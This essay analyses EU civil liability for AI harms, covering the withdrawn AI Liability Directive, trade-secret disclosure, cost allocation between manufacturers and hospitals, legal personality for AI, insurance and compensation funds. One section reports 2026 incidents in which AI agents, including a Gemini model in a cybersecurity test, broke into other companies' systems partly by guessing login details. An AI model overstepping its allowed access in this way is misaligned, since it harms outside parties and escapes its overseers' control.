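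The Commission defended limiting Article 3 of the proposed directive to high-risk systems by saying that the AI Act requires extensive records only for those systems, and that expecting similar records for other systems would be disproportionate. But Article 3 covered only evidence that a company already had, so the Commission could have extended it to other systems without requiring any new records.

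Hacker would instead ask whether a system is supposed to cause harm at all. A system that reads scans should not, so Hacker favours truly strict liability for such high-risk systems. A credit-scoring system unavoidably disadvantages some people by rejecting them, so its manufacturer or operator might face only rebuttable presumptions. Hacker also proposes safe harbours, conditions under which a company can be sure it is not liable, and wants legislators to express them in numbers where possible. Those numbers could supply the benchmark for acceptable error that the PLD lacks, although somebody would still have to choose a figure for each use.

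The withdrawal affects Hacker's article less than it affects the evaluation by De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing, because Hacker's design could still serve as a model for new legislation.

### Trade secrets and the claimant's part in the trial

Grozdanovski is concerned with whether claimants can take a meaningful part in the trial. A right to request documents does not let them do so if the documents that matter stay secret. If only the judge and a court-appointed expert see the manufacturer's error analysis, the patient cannot point out that it omitted people with scarred lungs.

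The manufacturer also has a legitimate interest in keeping its training methods secret. They may be its most valuable asset, a competitor could exploit them, and no court can make them secret again after a leak. Even the patient's expert poses a risk, since he or she might later work for a competitor.

The AILD required courts to weigh these interests and allowed them to limit who could read a document or attend a hearing. Recital 20 also required them to consider the right to a fair trial. In lawsuits over the theft of trade secrets, a 2016 EU directive guarantees that at least one person from each party, along with the parties' lawyers, has access to the documents and hearings. The AILD did not repeat that guarantee.

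The directive's presumption of fault for disobeying a disclosure order would not have solved the problem. A manufacturer could have kept its secret by defying the order and accepting the presumption. But if the court had refused to order disclosure because of the secret, the presumption would not have applied, and the patient would have had neither the evidence nor the presumption to rely on.

In the scan case, a compromise seems possible because the patient mainly needs error rates by patient group and image quality, which the manufacturer can provide without revealing its code or the model's internal parameters. The conflict is sharper if the patient alleges that the manufacturer chose its training data carelessly, because the evidence is then nearly the same information the manufacturer wants to keep secret.

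Courts have moved towards this kind of compromise in data-protection law. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. The judgment does not entitle anyone to the algorithm itself. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Grozdanovski's question remains relevant to disclosure under the PLD.

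### Withdrawal

The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the AILD. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and said it would consider another proposal or a different approach. The announcement followed criticism of European AI regulation by US Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks this pressure may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal was already in difficulty.

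The European Parliament was divided over the AILD. According to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its Legal Affairs Committee had planned to vote on the proposal in January 2026. But in May 2025 the Internal Market Committee called it premature and unnecessary and recommended rejection. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, made the withdrawal formal and recorded that the Commission had approved it on 16 July. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that on 3 December the committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court.

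### What national law and the principle of effectiveness offer

The patient's claim against the hospital therefore depends on national law, which sometimes gives more help than the AILD would have. Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, a court presumes that a gross treatment error caused the injury if the error was generally capable of causing it. The AILD would have left the patient to prove that link. French courts can order an investigation before a lawsuit if someone has a legitimate reason to secure evidence. Patients in other countries may have neither advantage. In 2022, the Commission predicted that companies and victims would face 27 different liability regimes without EU rules.

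The EU principle of effectiveness bars national rules that make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise a right, but only if that right comes from EU law. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case under the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice allowed French courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused a disease, even though medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. It did not allow them to treat certain facts as automatic proof.

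An ordinary negligence claim against the hospital rests on national law, so the principle does not directly help the patient. The patient might try to bring the claim within EU law by relying on the AI Act's duty to follow a system's instructions. In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, the Court of Justice held that EU rules on vehicle approval protect individual buyers, so member states must give them a right to compensation. A court could reason the same way about the AI Act and patients, but this is uncertain. In any case, the duty does not apply to the use of the scan reader until August 2028.

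### The 2026 debate on new liability rules

Liability returned to the political agenda after AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems. In September 2026 Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents.

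On 22 October the European Parliament debated global AI governance, including the AILD. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the directive a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring it back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued in an interview that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

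On the other side, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he said the Commission had supported the AILD but met "big reluctance" in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. He added that the AI Act and the PLD already cover some aspects of liability.

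Benifei's point is a good answer to Kokalari, because a rulebook without compensation leaves victims to bear their losses. The phone charger example is a weaker argument for new legislation, because the PLD already makes the manufacturer liable if an AI product injures someone at home, provided that the product is defective and new enough for the directive to apply. The gaps are in claims against operators, losses that the PLD excludes and harm before a product reaches the market.

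The break-ins fall largely into these gaps. The victims were companies, which cannot claim under the PLD, and the models were undergoing tests. But the 2022 text of the AILD would not have helped these companies much either. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, which would not normally include a general-purpose model in an internal test. It would have presumed a causal link between the developer's fault and what the agent did, but the developers' own reports may already make that link easy to prove. The companies would still have had to establish how carefully a developer must isolate its tests, and whether national law compensates the cost of investigating an intrusion that damaged nothing.

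Van Sparrentak's broader act would fit these incidents better, but it would require more of national governments, which could not agree even on the AILD's limited rules of evidence. The break-ins may have changed some governments' minds. But the October debate took place in the Parliament, and Síkela had blamed the deadlock mainly on the Council.

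## Who should pay: manufacturers, operators, insurers or the AI system itself

In the 2022 discussion version of *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz look for the liability rule that minimises the cost of harm plus the cost of preventing it. Some accidents are acceptable under this test, because each further reduction in risk usually costs more than the last. Where several parties could reduce a risk, the test favours placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can do so most cheaply.

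### The cheapest way to miss fewer tumours

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital's scan reader misses five tumours in every 1,000 scans and each miss causes €200,000 of harm. The manufacturer could test the system more thoroughly, or the hospital could have a radiologist reread every scan.

| Precaution, per 1,000 scans | Cost of precaution | Missed tumours | Cost of harm | Total cost |
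|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 5 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Extra testing by the manufacturer | €150,000 | 3 | €600,000 | €750,000 |
| Second reading by the hospital | €500,000 | 2 | €400,000 | €900,000 |
| Both | €650,000 | 1 | €200,000 | €850,000 |

Extra testing alone is the cheapest option. Adding a second reading would prevent another €400,000 of harm but cost €500,000, so under the cost-benefit test, three missed tumours are acceptable. Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that people may have ethical objections to this kind of calculation.

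If the manufacturer alone is strictly liable, it pays €1,000,000 without testing and €750,000 with it, so it tests. If the hospital alone is strictly liable, it orders second readings, because they reduce its costs from €1,000,000 to €900,000. The manufacturer then pays nothing either way and does not test. One fewer patient suffers a missed tumour under hospital liability than under manufacturer liability, but the total cost is €150,000 higher.

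A contract can correct this. If the hospital pays the manufacturer to test, the hospital can drop the second reading and bear €600,000 of harm, which is €300,000 less than before. Any fee between €150,000 and €300,000 leaves both better off and brings the total back to €750,000. But the hospital has to be able to check that the manufacturer did the tests, and a small clinic may have little power to change a large manufacturer's standard terms.

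Splitting every payment equally between the two is less reliable. With the figures in the table, the manufacturer would still test, because it would spend €150,000 to save €200,000. If testing cost €250,000, the manufacturer would not test, even though testing would still be the cheapest solution overall.

Sometimes one party's care is useless without the other's. A self-driving car, for example, needs both reliable sensors and working software. In an example from Buiten and colleagues, carelessness by either of two parties raises the chance of a €1 million accident from 3% to 5%, which adds €20,000 of expected harm. If they share the damage equally, each party's care saves it only €10,000. The proposed remedy is to make each pay €400,000 after an accident, so that a careless party expects to pay 5% of that, or €20,000. However, a court would need to know both percentages, and it often won't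 know them for a new AI system.

The defect requirement in the PLD raises a similar problem. If courts treat five misses as a defect and three as acceptable, the manufacturer still has good reason to test, but the patients bear the remaining €600,000 of harm. Under truly strict liability, the manufacturer would pay that sum and probably pass some of it on in the price. The court also wouldn't have to decide how many misses are acceptable.

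All this assumes that injured patients get compensation. If only one in three does, testing reduces the manufacturer's payments by about €133,000, which is less than the testing costs. The rules on disclosure and presumptions can therefore affect how safe a system is, as well as who bears the loss.

### More liability for manufacturers, some for operators

Buiten and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should bear more of the liability as control shifts to them. They would judge whether a system is defective by the error rate of all systems running the same algorithm rather than by a single mistake. They reject making manufacturers pay for every harm a fully autonomous system causes. Manufacturers could avoid such a rule by not marketing anything as fully autonomous and by filling the manual with situations the user must monitor.

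They would also keep operators liable, because operators decide where to use a system, install its updates and profit from it. But they would consider strict liability for operators only in particular sectors or applications, since the danger depends on the use. They suggest "autonomy labels", modelled on the EU's energy labels, to tell buyers how much supervision a system needs. A court could use the label to divide responsibility between manufacturer and operator. However, manufacturers might avoid making a system more autonomous, even where that would be safer, because a label showing greater autonomy would increase their liability.

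The table assumes the second reader catches three of the five tumours the system misses. Botero Arcila gives reasons to doubt such assumptions. Research on people who supervise automated systems shows they often defer to the machine, depart from its advice in biased ways, or cannot take over in time. In the Tesla case, Hsu's lawyer said the warning to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before the impact. If radiologists see the system's result first and mostly agree with it, they might catch only one of the five tumours. The hospital would then spend €500,000 to prevent €200,000 of harm, and the total cost would rise to €1,300,000.

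Botero Arcila reports that American courts tend to blame the human supervisor rather than the company that designed or deployed the system. A Commission expert group found that European laws similarly often assume the person at the controls has full control. Boeing also initially blamed the pilots for the 737 MAX crashes.

A hospital normally has to pay for its employees' negligence, so the radiologist would rarely bear the loss. But focusing on the radiologist's mistake can still divert a case from the decisions that made it likely, such as setting a workload of four seconds per scan. Botero Arcila proposed extending the AILD to every combination of human and AI system, whatever the human's role, and letting courts order disclosure for any opaque and complex system. The Commission has withdrawn the AILD, so there is no longer a proposal to which these changes could be made.

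### One strictly liable operator

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for a single operator of each high-risk system. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use, normally the last business in contact with the victim. For the missed tumour, that is the hospital. The patient would not have to prove fault or a defect, and the hospital could escape liability only because of force majeure or perhaps extreme recklessness by the patient. After paying the patient, the hospital could sue the manufacturer to recover the money.

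Bertolini's main reason is uncertainty about causes. In one of the study's examples, a driver with an AI-controlled prosthesis leaves the road and dies. The cause could be a driving error, a misread nerve signal, bad maintenance or an appointment the driver missed. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any liable party, does not help here, because a court must first establish which parties are liable.

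Buiten and colleagues choose a liability rule for its effect on behaviour, but Bertolini doubts that such rules have much measurable effect on safety. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has increased investment in safety, and gives more weight to safety regulation and companies' reputations. If Bertolini is right, the extra €150,000 in the hospital's case matters less than whether the patient can quickly find someone to pay.

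The right to recover from the manufacturer could also restore some of the lost incentive. A hospital that has paid 30 patients can show a pattern of errors that no single patient could see. It would have the system's logs, and its claim would be large enough to justify hiring experts.

The proposal works less well in the prosthesis case. If the claimant must still show that the AI system caused the crash, the uncertainty remains. Bertolini would instead look at who supplied the system under their own name or was using it professionally at the time. Applied literally, this test could make the prosthesis company pay for an ordinary driving mistake.

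Strict liability for operators could also discourage hospitals from using a safer system. Suppose careful radiologists working without AI miss seven tumours per 1,000 scans. A hospital relying on them pays nothing for those misses, because it is not at fault. If it switches to the tested system, the number of misses falls to three, but the hospital must pay for all of them. Buiten and colleagues warn about this effect where AI mainly benefits people other than the party that pays. One solution would be strict liability for all missed tumours, with or without AI, but that would be a much larger reform of medical law.

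The rule would also use the AI Act's high-risk category, which Hacker considers unsuitable for individual claims. Bertolini would accept it for consistency, while admitting that it isn't based on measured risk and that two similar industrial robots could be classified differently.

### AI as a tool, and AI as a legal person

In their 2015 article, Čerka and colleagues argued that a tool has no will of its own, so the person on whose behalf it operates should be responsible for the results. They cited Article 12 of a United Nations convention on electronic contracts, which they read as making a person responsible for the messages of a computer programmed on their behalf. Because the convention concerns contracts, it supports claims over other harms, such as a tumour missed by an AI system, only by analogy.

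Two years later, *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?* (2017) started instead from the premise that systems that learn from experience can reach decisions independently of their developers, so the law can no longer treat them as mere objects. They may even act in a person's best interests against that person's wishes, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as tools. Čerka and colleagues argued that recognising AI systems as subjects of law would make it easier for the systems to take part in legal dealings. They compared AI systems with natural persons and with artificial ones such as companies, and concluded that a system would have only the rights and duties that legislators expressly gave it.

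An AI system's ability to learn is a weak argument for giving it legal personality, because it explains why nobody foresaw an error but not who should pay for it. A newborn child has legal personality without making any decisions, and companies have it because legislators found it useful to separate a business's assets and debts from those of its owners. The better argument for AI personality is therefore the practical one that it might give victims one clear defendant.

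In 2017 a European Parliament resolution asked the Commission to consider making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for the damage they cause. Bertolini interprets this as a technical device like corporate personality, not a claim that robots resemble people, and thinks many of its critics misunderstood it. The Commission's expert group rejected the idea in 2019 because it considered personality unnecessary for liability purposes, since existing persons and companies can answer for the harm.

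The practical difficulty is that an AI system without assets or insurance can't pay anyone, so somebody would have to fund it. Suppose the manufacturer gives the scan reader €300,000 of its own for every 1,000 scans, and the law then shields the manufacturer from further claims. Patients suffer €1,000,000 of harm without testing and €600,000 with it. Either amount would use up the system's money, so the manufacturer would save nothing by spending €150,000 on tests. It would have a reason to test only if it had to provide more than €750,000. If the law did not shield the manufacturer, patients would sue it anyway and would gain little from being able to sue the system too.

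In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on liability for AI harms. The statement does not bind the courts, but few cases have reached them so far. English law does not recognise AI systems as persons. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that vicarious liability means answering for another person's wrong, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does.

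This reveals a problem in the 2015 article, which described AI as a tool but also concluded that vicarious liability sometimes applies. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer other than the hospital, and the scan reader cannot be one if it is only a tool. The hospital can still be vicariously liable for a radiologist who uses the tool carelessly. Legislators could create a similar liability for harm caused by AI systems without making the systems legal persons. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (2025) examines whether this would suit employers who use autonomous systems for work that only people could do before.

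### Compulsory insurance

Under compulsory liability insurance, the law decides who is liable and requires that party to buy a policy. The insurer pays injured patients, which protects them if a small manufacturer goes bankrupt. But the insurer normally pays only if the policyholder is liable, so patients still face the difficulty of proving liability.

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to have insurance. Compensation for death or injury would have been limited to €2 million for a single operation of the system, so ten people with equally serious injuries from that operation would have received at most €200,000 each. Bertolini objects that this limit could be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car crash.

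Buiten and colleagues point out that insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If every manufacturer of scan readers pays the same premium, spending €150,000 on testing does not lower a manufacturer's premium. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) therefore recommends premiums that depend on safety standards and certification, much as car insurers give discounts for safe driving. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a tested system would cost €600,000 to insure and an untested one €1,000,000, so the manufacturer would test. The insurer could also make the manufacturer pay part of each loss. If the manufacturer had to pay the first €80,000 for every missed tumour, testing would save it €160,000, slightly more than testing costs.

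Cars are the usual model because drivers in Europe already need liability insurance. In *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (CLSR, 2015), Schellekens considered traffic insurance alongside product liability. The feared "chilling effect" is that manufacturers will delay or abandon a useful product because they cannot predict what they will owe.

Britain has since passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer compensate victims when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is responsible, including the manufacturer. This spares the victim a dispute about software and leaves it to the insurer, which is better able to pursue it because it sees many accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* (Luik and Kinkar, 2025) explores whether insurance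 could eventually replace liability law for fully autonomous vehicles.

The car model fits hospitals less well, because even an insurer that pays regardless of fault would have to estimate how much of the patient's harm the delay caused.

### Compensation funds

A guarantee fund pays victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect it. In the EU, these funds compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, usually with money from motor insurers. A similar fund for AI would help victims when a manufacturer had illegally failed to insure its system, but not a patient who could not prove a defect, because that patient would have no valid claim.

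A no-fault fund pays for certain injuries whether or not anyone is liable. New Zealand has had a broad public scheme like this since 1974, financed by levies and taxes. If the supermarket's recipe for chlorine gas had injured a customer there, the customer could have claimed from the scheme but generally could not have sued the supermarket for compensation. A no-fault fund avoids most arguments about opacity and fault, though its administrators must still decide whether an injury is covered.

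The fund's effect on safety depends on who finances it. If taxpayers do, or if every manufacturer pays the same levy per scan, the manufacturer of a dangerous system pays no more than its competitors. Charging a higher levy for systems that have caused more harm would reduce this problem, as would letting the fund recover money from careless companies. The 2017 resolution asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers and others who contributed to a fund. That would encourage them to contribute but could leave them with too little reason to test, as could the scan reader's own €300,000.

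### Whether insurers can cover AI risks

Insurers need to estimate the frequency and size of losses. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, points to the same problems of foreseeability and causation that claimants face. Strict liability would remove the question of fault, so an insurer would mainly need to know how often the scan reader misses tumours and how much each miss costs. Bertolini expects a clear rule of this kind to make the risk easier to insure.

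A more serious difficulty is that many copies of an AI system can fail at once. A radiologist's mistakes affect one hospital, so an insurer covering hundreds of hospitals can predict its total payments fairly well. But if a faulty update causes an AI system to miss seven more tumours per 1,000 scans, and hospitals run a million scans before anyone notices, it will miss 7,000 more tumours. At €200,000 each, the harm comes to €1.4 billion. Covering more hospitals that use the same system would only increase the insurer's loss.

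Insurers can cap payouts or exclude such events, which leaves the largest losses with the manufacturer or the victims. Governments have dealt with a comparable problem in nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable and must carry insurance or other financial security, and a supplementary convention adds public money for very large accidents. A similar scheme for AI would compensate patients harmed by a faulty update, but taxpayers would bear part of a risk that the manufacturer could have reduced by testing.
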